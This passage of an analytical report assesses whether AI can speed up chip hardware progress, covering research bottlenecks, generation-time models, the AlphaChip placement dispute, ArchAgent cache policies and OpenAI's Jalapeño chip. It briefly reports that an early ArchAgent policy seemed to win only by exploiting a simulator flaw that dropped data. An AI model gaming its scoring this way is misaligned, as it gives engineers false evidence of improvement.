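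Davidson, Halperin and colleagues concede that the reply fails if some tasks can never be automated. In that case h stops falling and research input reaches a ceiling. Jones and Tonetti list negotiating a delicate business deal among the tasks that people may still do for decades, and chip designers depend on such deals with TSMC and the memory makers.

The limit on the gain can still be high. If AI did 95% of research tasks with unlimited productivity, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of 3.6 times with σ at 0.3 and 20 times with σ at 0.5. Those figures assume that nobody moves to the remaining 5% of tasks. Moving everyone to those tasks could multiply the gain by up to another 20, though some people may lack the skills, such as a layout engineer asked to negotiate. In the model, a few permanently human tasks would rule out infinite growth, but hardware could become far cheaper before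 those tasks mattered.

### Research that needs machines and wafers

Even if AI did all the thinking, hardware research would still need physical equipment. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) starts from the idea that producing anything takes both physical action and instructions, and that neither is any use without the other. For example, a recipe for etching a wafer is a set of instructions, and testing it means running a wafer through a machine.

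Etching uses an electrically charged gas, or plasma, to carve features into the wafer. Engineers develop a recipe by adjusting the machine's settings until the result is acceptable. The equipment maker Lam Research says in its slides that trying one recipe costs $1,000 and takes half a day, using a laboratory reactor that costs over $1 million. A reactor running nonstop could therefore test only two recipes a day, or about 730 a year, even if the AI system choosing them thought a thousand times as fast as an engineer.

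This makes data scarce. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* describes a "little data problem" in which each new stack of materials on a wafer comes with few clean measurements. A machine-learning model trained on so few tends to memorise them instead of finding a general pattern. According to the IEEE Electron Devices Society's *Human–Machine Collaboration for Improving Semiconductor Process Development*, the rising cost of developing plasma processes is a bottleneck in chipmaking, and the high cost of data makes it hard to build a model that is accurate to the atomic scale.

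In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Kanarik and colleagues tested algorithms under these conditions with a game in which engineers and algorithms competed to develop a simulated process at the lowest cost. Semiconductor Engineering's *Virtual Process Game To Benchmark Performance of Humans And Computers* reports that engineers did better in the early stages, while algorithms were far cheaper near the end, when what remained was meeting tight tolerances. Letting expert engineers start and algorithms finish halved the cost of reaching the target compared with engineers alone.

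Halving the cost of one part of process development is useful, but it is a one-time reduction and does not make costs keep falling faster. The study also tested an older kind of AI, statistical optimisers that chose each trial from the results of earlier ones. Current AI systems can also draw on published physics and chemistry, so they may need fewer trials in the early stages, where the engineers had the advantage, but they would still need some.

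Simulation can ease the shortage of trials. Lam Research says that simulating one recipe costs $0.11 and takes eight minutes, after it spent about $100,000 programming the simulator for one type of etching. It trained a neural network on 240,533 simulations, which cost about $30,000. The same number of real trials would have cost $240 million and taken one reactor about 330 years. The company acknowledges that its virtual processes don't predict real ones precisely, but still finds them very useful for learning. AI labour could probably improve simulators, which would reduce the number of real trials, but a final check on wafers would still be needed.

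Money can also relieve the shortage. The $41 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for a one-gigawatt AI campus would pay for about 40,000 laboratory etching reactors, if suppliers could build that many. But each reactor tests only one step. To find out whether a new transistor can be manufactured, engineers have to send wafers through hundreds of steps on many different machines. The best place to do that is a working fab, which also has to make chips for customers.

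### How well thought can replace equipment

*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) gives the closest general estimate of this trade-off. It compares US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 with the number of researchers and the stock of research capital, which includes laboratories and computers. The estimated elasticity of substitution between capital and researchers is 0.7 to 0.8. This is below 1, so more researchers can't fully make up for a lack of equipment, but it is well above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks.

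Forethought assumes that thinking work makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. If the other 40% is equipment and stays fixed, the constant-elasticity formula gives the following results.

| Elasticity between thought and equipment | Research output with 1,000 times the thinking work | Research output with unlimited thinking work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 times | unlimited |
| 0.8 | 15 times | 39 times |
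| 0.7 | 7 times | 8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

The middle rows only partly support the sceptics. A sevenfold rise in research output is much less than the 63-fold rise in the top row, but with the historical r of 5 it would eventually add about 14 doublings of hardware quality. To show that the gain would be small, the sceptics need a lower elasticity, a lower r or some other obstacle.

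Patents across the whole US economy may also be a poor guide to chip research. Research on manufacturing processes could depend on equipment more than average, and architecture research could depend on it much less, since engineers can test most of a chip's logic in software before sending the design to be manufactured.

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk interpret their results as showing that finding ideas takes increasingly sophisticated equipment, not that ideas themselves are getting harder to find. Over the period they studied, the effective supply of research capital lagged behind that of research labour and held back output. If the same is true of chips, AI would add research labour, which is already relatively plentiful. The case for a limited gain also depends on the stock of equipment growing slowly. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka treat physical action as essential but still expect economic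 growth to become about ten times faster, because machines in their model eventually supply both the action and the instructions.

AI companies face a comparable problem, since their researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute alike, which means labour could easily replace compute. It fell to about zero when they assumed that useful experiments must get larger as the largest models do, in which case extra labour without extra experiments would achieve little or nothing.

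The two results can't both be right, and the data are too thin to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute. Using a different approach in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress in algorithms would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9% per point, and it has been rising.

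These studies are only an analogy for hardware. An AI company can rent more chips and run an experiment overnight, while a chip company may wait months for a batch of test wafers. We therefore can't tell from the software results how tightly equipment limits chip research. A finding that labour easily replaces compute would be weak evidence that labour replaces fabs.

### Generation time

More equipment allows researchers to run more trials at once, but it doesn't make a wafer pass through hundreds of steps any sooner. Ord considers this kind of delay decisive for whether growth can reach a singularity. He calls the time taken by the nth trip round a feedback loop T_n and the improvement made on that trip ΔA_n. His theorem states that a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

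- T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … adds up to a finite number.
- ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … grows without limit.

If the trip times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date. Each trip adds a finite improvement, so the total improvement by that date is finite too. If the trip times have a finite sum, infinitely many trips fit in before that much time has passed, and even small improvements can add up to infinity.

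A large improvement on each trip around the loop can't compensate for trips that take too long. In an example from Ord, the trips take times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each one multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. Capability rises extremely fast but never reaches a singularity, because the times add up to infinity. If the times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, a singularity follows even when the nth trip adds only 1/n to capability.

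Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use equations in which better hardware immediately starts to produce more AI labour. If each trip around this loop instead takes at least some minimum time, meeting the explosion condition (a sum above 1) still makes growth speed up, but it no longer leads to a singularity.

Hardware has some of the longest delays of any AI feedback loop.

| Step | Time | Source |
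|---|---|---|
| Trying one etching recipe | half a day | Lam Research |
| Designing a cutting-edge chip | a year or longer | IAPS |
| Bringing a new technology into existing fabs | months | Forethought |
| Producing a stock of the new chips | many more months | Forethought |
| Building a gigawatt data centre | about two years | Epoch AI |
| Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography | decades | Ord |

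New processes and factories also take years. TSMC began volume production on its 5-nanometre process in 2020, its 3-nanometre process at the end of 2022 and its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. It started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

AI labour can shorten these times by different amounts. Chip design is mostly thinking, and OpenAI's nine-month chip design suggests that it can take less than a year. Developing a new kind of lithography takes decades, and that time includes a lot of thinking as well as building and testing prototypes. Etching a wafer or pouring the foundations of a fab involves almost no thinking that AI could speed up.

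Suppose each new chip doubles price-performance and takes a year to design, then another year to manufacture in quantity and install. Suppose also that AI speeds up only the design work.

| Speed of design work | Length of one cycle | Doublings in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 24 months | 5 |
| 10 times faster | 13.2 months | 9.1 |
| 100 times faster | 12.1 months | 9.9 |
| Instant | 12 months | 10 |

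Making design ten times faster than today makes progress nearly twice as fast, but all further speed-ups together add less than one doubling in ten years. Even if design took no time, only four doublings would fit into four years. Infinitely many fit into the same period in Solomonoff's model, where every part of the cycle speeds up with the computers.

Chip companies partly offset the delay by overlapping generations, which lets them release new chips more often than once per cycle. But overlapping doesn't shorten the feedback loop, because AI systems that design a chip still have to run on older ones. Fast sales growth also helps. The computing power of chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace the past year's chips provide about 60% of all the computing power sold so far. A better chip can therefore make up most of the world's supply within about a year of reaching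 volume production. If sales stopped growing and chips lasted five years, this would take about three years.

### What delay leaves open

Delay rules out a singularity but allows growth that is faster than exponential. In the example above, every chip doubles price-performance. If the extra AI labour instead made successive chips 2, 4, 8 and 16 times better than the ones before, price-performance would rise 1,024-fold in four one-year cycles. Ord argues that growth of this kind, which keeps speeding up without reaching a singularity, is the normal result when a strong feedback loop has a fixed generation time. For chips to follow such a path, ever larger improvements would have to remain available for a long time.

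Ord finds it more plausible that growth in AI as a whole will speed up while AI shortens the generation time, settle at a faster exponential rate once that time can't fall any further, and then level off as improvements run out. For hardware, this would be a slope change lasting some years. Ord warns that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous, since research that ran ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress each year.

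A large one-off gain is also possible, because the time it takes to bring a new chip into use doesn't depend on how much better the chip is. A design that improved price-performance tenfold could go through the same fabs in the same time as one that improved it by 10%. The tenfold improvement would bring forward more than seven years of progress at the baseline rate.

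## How well AI optimises circuits and chip layouts

The best-documented improvements that AI has made to chips so far are much smaller than tenfold and come from narrow tasks, such as arranging the parts of a chip, shrinking one circuit or deciding which data a cache should keep. A program can score every attempt at these tasks, so an AI system can learn from thousands of attempts without anyone manufacturing a chip. According to the Tom's Hardware article *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, chip designers are adopting AI where problems are structured and the programs that judge the results are robust. The weakness is that the AI improves whatever the program measures, even if engineers want something slightly different.

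Engineers judge a circuit by its power, performance and area. Power is the electricity it uses, nearly all of which turns into heat. Performance usually means speed. Signals have to arrive before the next tick of the chip's clock, and engineers record how late the latest signal is (worst negative slack) and the combined delay of all the late signals (total negative slack). Area is the silicon the circuit takes up, and more circuits fit on a chip if they are smaller. The three goals conflict, since extra gates can make a circuit faster but take more area and power. A fair comparison therefore covers all three or holds one fixed, such as by comparing the area of two equally fast circuits.

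### Placing the parts of a chip by reinforcement learning

AlphaChip is Google's system for floorplanning, or deciding where the parts of a chip go. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues introduced the method in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and published it in *Nature* as *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing units. Each block contains macros, which are large ready-made parts such as memory arrays, and up to millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates. Long wires between these components slow the chip down, and wires that crowd together may be impossible to route. Engineers used to revise a layout for months, waiting up to 72 hours for design software to evaluate each version.

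In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward and adjusts itself to earn higher rewards. AlphaChip treats floorplanning as a game in which it places one macro at a time. The state is everything it knows at that point: the parts and their connections, the macros already in place and the macro to place next. An action puts that macro on one square of a grid, excluding squares where it would break a hard limit. The reward is zero until all the macros are in place. A conventional program then spreads out clusters of standard cells, and AlphaChip receives:

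reward = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

The formula is a proxy for the quality engineers want. All three of its terms are quick estimates, and it leaves out power and timing, which engineers can measure properly only after other software has finished the layout.

AlphaChip is also pre-trained on other blocks before it lays out a new one. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict the reward of 10,000 layouts, so that it learned to recognise useful features of a block. They then trained the full system on up to 20 blocks for 48 hours. It could then lay out an unfamiliar block in less than a second, and up to six hours of further training on that block improved the result. Layouts improved as the number of pre-training blocks rose from 2 to 20.

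Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with human designers on five blocks from Google's AI chips (TPUs). The table gives their timing results and the percentage changes in area and power calculated from their figures.

| Block | Latest signal, human → AlphaChip (trillionths of a second late) | Total lateness, human → AlphaChip (billionths of a second) | Change in area | Change in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
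| 1 | 136 → 84 | 47.6 → 23.3 | +0.1% | −4.0% |
| 2 | 75 → 59 | 98.1 → 170 | −16.3% | −12.1% |
| 3 | 18 → 11 | 0.2 → 2.2 | −0.2% | −2.8% |
| 4 | 58 → 52 | 17.9 → 0.7 | −0.5% | +1.8% |
| 5 | 107 → 68 | 97.2 → 141 | −0.6% | +1.5% |

Across the five blocks, AlphaChip's layouts used 2.6% less area and 3.8% less power than the human ones. Without block 2, those savings fall to 0.3% and 0.9%. The worst timing violation was smaller in every block, but the sum of all violations rose in three of them. Even by Google's own figures, AlphaChip mainly saved design time, and its layouts were only slightly better.

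Google has continued to use AlphaChip. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the Trillium generation and seven in Google's Axion processor. It also describes a blind test from 2020 on 20 TPU blocks, in which the engineer responsible for each block ranked unlabelled layouts and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with ties on the remaining blocks, and it produced the best layout more often than human experts did. Goldie and colleagues reported the rankings but not the power, timing and area figures behind them.

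This record is good evidence that Google's chip engineers found the layouts worth using, since a poor layout would harm a product worth billions of dollars. It doesn't show how much worse the chips would have been with other software. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes that Google has not given a detailed update on AlphaChip since 2024.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

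Critics asked whether older methods that need less computing power could do the same job. One is simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s. It starts with any layout and randomly moves and swaps components, sometimes accepting a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. In 2022 a separate group at Google reported in an unpublished paper that well-implemented annealing beat AlphaChip. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, reached a similar conclusion using public chip designs.

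The chip-design researcher Igor Markov drew on both studies in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), objecting that the six-hour running time left out pre-training, that the *Nature* article said nothing about the skill or effort of the human designers, and that five secret blocks were too few for such noisy measurements. Markov also alleged research misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. In September 2024, after an investigation, *Nature* published an addendum from AlphaChip's developers and removed a note warning readers about the claims. Markov replied that the addendum left the main concerns unanswered.

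Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group hadn't tested their method properly, because it had skipped pre-training, used far less computing power, stopped training too soon and chosen test chips designed for old manufacturing processes. They had found that on Ariane, a public processor design, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it achieved in six hours with pre-training.

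Cheng and colleagues then repeated their work with most of these objections in mind. A journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

| | *Nature* article | First San Diego test | Updated San Diego test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | up to 20 blocks, 48 hours | none | Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
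| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Programs gathering experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Manufacturing processes | 7 nm or newer | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

They also doubled the length of training, and cited a paper by Google researchers to argue that the remaining difference in hardware would make AlphaChip slower but wouldn't worsen its layouts. Their main test covered three public designs, each in three manufacturing processes. Annealing gave shorter wiring than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases and a better score on AlphaChip's reward formula in six. AlphaChip did better on total lateness in more than half. A commercial program from Cadence produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in all nine. On the two larger designs, layouts by human experts used about 2% to 6% less power than AlphaChip's, and each took the experts less than 12 hours.

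AlphaChip also needed much more computing. If a GPU counts as ten ordinary processors, it used about 21,500 processor-hours on one of the larger designs, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than three for Cadence's program.

In the updated test, AlphaChip reached a good layout for the ordinary Ariane design about as quickly without pre-training as with it, contrary to Google's finding. But on a version four times as large, training from scratch failed repeatedly, and only pre-trained models produced a usable layout. Annealing still did better than AlphaChip on this larger version.

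AlphaChip's reward may be part of the explanation. Cheng and colleagues made 30 good layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane and compared AlphaChip's scores with the final measurements. The rank correlation was 0.32 for power and below 0.1 for both measures of timing, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. Goldie and colleagues had responded to an earlier version of this finding by saying that weak proxies are common in machine learning and can still be useful.

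Both sides have tested AlphaChip on Ariane, but only Google can test it on TPU blocks, which it has not released. Nobody outside the company can therefore repeat the *Nature* comparison, and Google did not supply benchmark results when *Communications of the ACM* asked for them. The San Diego group left a newer version of AlphaChip, which places standard cells with better software, out of its main comparison because it wanted to test the original claims. Both sides could be right if AlphaChip works best on blocks like the ones it was trained on. Everyone in the dispute also has a stake in it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped to create AlphaChip. Kahng is the senior author of a rival program that AlphaChip beat, according to the *Nature* article. Markov co-wrote the unpublished Google paper and has worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

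On public designs, the evidence now favours the critics. For TPUs, the only evidence comes from inside Google, and it conflicts. AlphaChip's developers report that it beat human experts and commercial software, but the unpublished paper reported that annealing beat AlphaChip in tests that, according to Markov, included 20 TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues reply that a Google review committee found the paper's conclusions unsupported by its experiments. Beating human designers can also exaggerate what AI adds, because ordinary software had already automated much of this task and the gain from AI is only the margin over that software.

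Research on learned placement has continued. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists seven later systems. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts instead of writing a formula for it, which could address the weak proxy. But Cheng and colleagues complain that many of AlphaChip's successors have been tried only on old contest designs, without measurements of the finished chip.

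### Adders and standard cells

Nvidia's researchers applied reinforcement learning to smaller parts, where the score can be closer to what engineers want. One target was the adder, a circuit found throughout any processor. To add two numbers, it has to work out which columns receive a carry from the column before. Working out many carries at once is faster than working them out one after another, but it takes more gates and therefore more area. Parallel prefix circuits offer many compromises between speed and area.

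*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) trained a system to build these circuits from scratch. It evaluated each design by running it through synthesis, the software step that turns a logical description into actual gates, instead of using a rough formula. At the same speed, the resulting adders took up to 16.0% less area than existing designs for 32-bit numbers and up to 30.2% less for 64-bit numbers. These are the largest savings at any speed, so a typical adder would gain less. Although the system had trained with open-source tools, its adders could also beat those from a commercial tool when built from an industrial set of cells.

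Standard cells are smaller still, but each new manufacturing process needs a library of thousands of them, and every layout has to obey a growing number of complicated rules. *NVCell* (2021) describes a program that lays them out automatically, using reinforcement learning to find efficient placements and fix rule violations. For over 90% of the single-row cells in an industrial library, its layouts were as small as the existing ones or smaller. Because that figure includes layouts that only matched the existing ones, it is stronger evidence that the program saves engineers' work than that it saves silicon.

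Nvidia later added a language model that groups a cell's components before the layout program runs. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024) reports that, on a set of data-storing cells for a 2-nanometre process, this method produced cells up to 19.4% smaller than an earlier automatic method did, and 23.5% more layouts that passed all the checks.

### A cache policy in two days

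In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) had AI design cache replacement policies. This task is closer to invention than optimising adders or layouts, which are problems that engineers have already defined. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data a processor may soon need. When the cache is full, the replacement policy determines which data to discard, and a bad choice leaves the processor waiting for slower memory. The standard measure of success is the number of instructions the processor completes per clock cycle.

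ArchAgent uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and build on the versions that score best. The researchers gave it the code of an existing policy, Mockingjay, and some background literature, and limited each new policy to 48 kilobytes for its own records. A simulator scored each new version by running recorded programs with it. To save time, the researchers used short simulations during the search and longer ones to check the best versions.

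They ran the search on recordings of Google's data-centre software and on SPEC 2006, a standard set of test programs. The gains in the table are relative to a simple policy that discards whatever has gone unused the longest.

| | Google workloads, four cores | SPEC 2006, one core |
|---|---|---|
| Length of search | 2 days | 18 days |
| Gain from best earlier policy | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| Gain from ArchAgent's policy | 8.2% | 8.0% |
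| Reported lead over best earlier policy | 5.3% | 0.9% |

The contrast seems to reflect diminishing returns. Researchers had been competing to improve cache replacement since 2010, and earlier work had found that existing policies achieved about 90% of the best possible hit rate on SPEC. Google's recordings had received much less attention. Mockingjay, the best earlier policy on SPEC, was 9.5% slower on them than the simple policy, so ArchAgent only had to beat an older design called SHiP. Any team that studied these programs could probably have found much of the 5.3% gain, although Gupta and colleagues estimate that this would have taken people months.

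Some of the contrast comes from the set-up. The search on Google's workloads used shorter simulations, so the number of days it took doesn't reflect difficulty alone. Its final check used longer stretches of the same 11 workloads, so it doesn't show that the policy would suit other software. The lead over SHiP fell to about 3% when prefetching (fetching data before the processor requests it) was turned off.

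Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent made its gains three to five times faster than people had developed earlier policies, which supports the optimists' view that AI can speed up design research. But its 0.9% gain on SPEC was about the same size as the previous human advance of 1.2%. In the ideas production function, reaching a similarly small improvement sooner would count as a rise in research effort with no change in β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Two searches are far too few to estimate β or the returns to research.

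A second version of the system found an even smaller gain in another well-studied area. In *ArchAgent v2*, Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used this version to design prefetchers for a 2026 competition. The first stage of the search alone evaluated more than 12,000 candidates, about half of which led to no improvement. After about two months, the resulting design beat the winning human design by 0.3% overall. It was about 2% better on single-core processors with slow memory connections but about 1.5% worse on multi-core ones. Gonzalez and colleagues say the language models were good at combining known ideas but added little that was new. They expect better models to find larger gains more quickly.

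In both projects, testing ideas took longer than coming up with them. One simulation can take more than 12 hours, and some multi-core simulations take two to four days because the simulator can't split a run across several processors. Engineers can test many candidates at once, but they have to wait for the results before making the next round of changes. The delays that sceptics expect in factories therefore also occur in work done entirely on computers, although faster simulators would shorten them.

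The score can also be wrong. An early ArchAgent policy seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%, but it had exploited a flaw in the simulator that dropped some data instead of writing it to memory. The simulator also doesn't show whether a policy would fit on a real chip or run fast enough, so engineers had to check the best policies by hand. Gupta and colleagues expect this checking to remain a key bottleneck unless someone automates it too.

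### From a better block to a better chip

Improving one circuit has a smaller effect on the chip as a whole. If adders filled 2% of a chip, making them 30% smaller would free only 0.6% of its area. On OpenAI's own chip, AI improved one type of multiplier by 56% but reduced the area of the matrix units by only 10%. A faster adder may not speed up the chip at all, because the slowest path sets the clock speed and a signal elsewhere may still arrive late. ArchAgent's policies are for general-purpose processors, which account for only part of the cost of an AI data centre.

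The *Nature* results give a rough idea of what better layout could save. If every block of an AI chip matched the average gains for the five TPU blocks, the chip would use 3.8% less power and 2.6% less area. More chips could then run on the same power supply. Electricity, buildings and power infrastructure make up about 27% of a data centre's yearly cost, so this would make each operation about 1% cheaper. The smaller area would save at most another 0.3%, since production accounts for only about a quarter of a chip's price. The total saving equals about two weeks of progress at the baseline rate of 37% a year, and it would be a one-time gain unless the layout tools kept improving.

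Speeding up layout might matter more than improving it. Mirhoseini and colleagues point out that architects could rarely compare many overall designs when evaluating each one took months of human effort. If a good layout takes hours, architects can try more arrangements of memory and computing units before choosing one, and the arrangement can affect performance far more than the position of a macro. AlphaChip doesn't choose the overall design, and a better score on one block is little evidence that an AI system could.

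## How much of a whole chip project AI can carry out

OpenAI used its own AI models throughout the development of its first chip, Jalapeño. Jalapeño is an inference chip, so it runs trained AI models instead of training new ones. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom, sent the final design for manufacturing (tape-out) in November 2025 and published test results in August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Jalapeño is probably the strongest example of AI-assisted design in a manufactured chip. But most of the figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its models can design chips.

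### Who did what on Jalapeño

People designed the architecture. They divided the processor into 64 slices and paired each with its own portion of the memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from the conference where OpenAI presented the chip. A fast network handles the exchanges between slices that AI models need most often.

AI did more of the work when engineers turned this architecture into RTL. They wrote over half of the core in XLS, an open-source system that converts code resembling ordinary software into Verilog, a standard language for RTL. In Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años*, Chris Leary of OpenAI says XLS suited AI because AI was much better at anything that looked like software. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that engineers could ask the models to analyse, change or write parts of the design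 and then check the results.

OpenAI's engineers also used AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, as speaking of "hundreds of them." The agents ran verification (checking that the logic does what it should), searched for ways to save area, and helped with timing closure (adjusting the design until every signal arrives on time).

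AI contributed far less to the physical design, which Broadcom and human engineers largely handled. Celestica, a manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks. OpenAI used conventional EDA software for sign-off, the final checks before tape-out. Ho says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that there is no real alternative to this software today.

The models took on a larger role again when the first chips came back from the factory in May 2026. A new chip needs kernels, the small programs that perform single operations such as multiplying matrices. In one test, the speed of an attention operation, a central step in language models, rose from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. The baseline for this nearly 290-fold gain was a very slow starting version rather than a skilled programmer's work. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading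 speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives a more useful comparison. For selected parts of one model, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing kernels written by human experts.

AI may also have influenced the architecture indirectly. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that the chip's cores depend on fetching data before they need it. This can bring them closer to their maximum speed, but it makes good kernels harder to write. OpenAI could accept this because Codex, its coding agent, would do the tedious tuning.

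### What the circuit figures measure

At Hot Chips, OpenAI compared several AI-optimised parts with human baseline designs.

| Part | What it does | Improvement | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | multiplies 16-bit numbers | 56% | power, performance and area combined |
| FP4 dot-product block | multiplies pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds the results | 21% | power, performance and area combined |
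| FP32 accumulator | keeps running totals in 32 bits | 10% | power, performance and area combined |
| Matrix units | multiply whole grids of numbers | 10% | area |
| SIMD units | apply one operation to many numbers at once | 8% | area |

Tom's Hardware presents the first three figures as gains in power, performance and area (PPA), rather than as reductions in size. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which goes through the presentation slide by slide, describes the 56% the same way. Neither account includes a formula for combining power, performance and area.

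A score that combines area and delay can improve by much more than the area shrinks. According to the Russian-language article *OpenAI ускорила разработку чипов AMD* (2026), the models made one of Jalapeño's multipliers 15% smaller and cut its delay from two clock cycles to one. If the score were area times delay, it would improve by 57.5%. OpenAI may have used a different formula, but a figure like 56% could arise this way without the circuit shrinking by half.

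The area figures are easier to interpret, though they aren't exact either. In November, OpenAI put the saving in the vector unit, which does the SIMD work, at 13% instead of 8%. The newer figure covers only standard cells, which may explain the difference. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI didn't specify the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions it assumed. If the matrix and SIMD units together filled half the processor, savings of 8% to 10% in those units would free 4% to 5% of its area.

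The optimisations seem to have saved human designers time more than they went beyond what those designers could do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that humans could have found all of them. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, he recalls experts recognising ideas already on their own lists, "20 things that would've taken them another month to get to".

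A new hardware team might have started from weak baselines, so results from an established chip company are a useful check. In November 2026, OpenAI described applying the same approach to chips from AMD, one of Nvidia's main competitors. The models rewrote RTL for important graphics processor blocks that engineers had already carefully optimised. Synopsys software checked that the new circuits behaved like the old ones. The best PPA gain was 14%. AMD put some of the changes into a design it has sent for manufacture and saved others for later chips. It also confirmed single-digit gains in blocks of a future flagship processor.

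OpenAI estimates that this work produced about a year's worth of improvements in under five months, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports. On that estimate, AI made optimisation about two and a half times as fast. The estimate doesn't show that AI can keep finding gains of this size after it has improved the same blocks several times.

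### Performance against Nvidia's chips

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three publicly available AI models. At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt. It completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast.

These comparisons divide each chip's output by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Chips can use less than their rated power, and Jalapeño used at most 550 watts. In the main comparison, every chip also generated text one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. Nvidia's chips can run faster if a small model predicts several tokens and a larger one checks them. When the GB300 used this method with the DeepSeek R1 model, Jalapeño's lead in work per watt fell from about 1.7 times to 1.5 times.

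Shan and colleagues watched the tests of Jalapeño in OpenAI's laboratory but didn't run their own full set of benchmarks. The tests used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000. AI agents work through long series of requests, which put more strain on the memory and the software that distributes the work. Shan and colleagues therefore prefer a newer benchmark that imitates such use, but they haven't seen Jalapeño's results on it.

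They also consider the comparison with the GB200 and GB300 somewhat unfair. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and were starting to reach customers in August 2026, when OpenAI had only engineering samples. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin had in published July results, at a similar cost per token.

AI-optimised circuits can explain only a small part of a 50% to 90% lead in work per watt, unless they saved far more power than area. OpenAI attributes Jalapeño's efficiency to designing the chip, memory, network and software together so that data moves as little as possible, and people made those design decisions. The project is therefore good evidence that AI can help a strong team build a competitive chip, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason the chip is competitive.

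### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI (2026) announced that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months. Both figures fit the dates OpenAI presented because they start from different events.

| Event | Date | Time from tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts hiring the team | mid-2024 | about 16 months before |
| Architecture concept | late 2024 | about a year before |
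| First RTL | February 2025 | 9 months before |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | none |
| First chips reach the laboratory | May 2026 | 6 months after |
| OpenAI plans to begin deployment | end of 2026 | about 13 months after |
| Most of the planned production | end of 2027 | about 2 years after |

Futurum Group says that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is considered fast for an advanced AI chip. OpenAI's Jalapeño took about a year over the same span, saving roughly 6 to 12 months, or between a third and a half of that time.

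AI was only one reason for the short schedule. OpenAI also credits its own engineers and Broadcom's experience, which probably mattered for the physical design. Reuse of existing designs is unlikely to explain the speed of the logic design. Tom's Hardware speculated from a photograph when OpenAI announced the chip that it might follow a standard Broadcom template, but Ho later said that OpenAI's engineers wrote most of the RTL from scratch, although the processor reuses some designs for its external connections.

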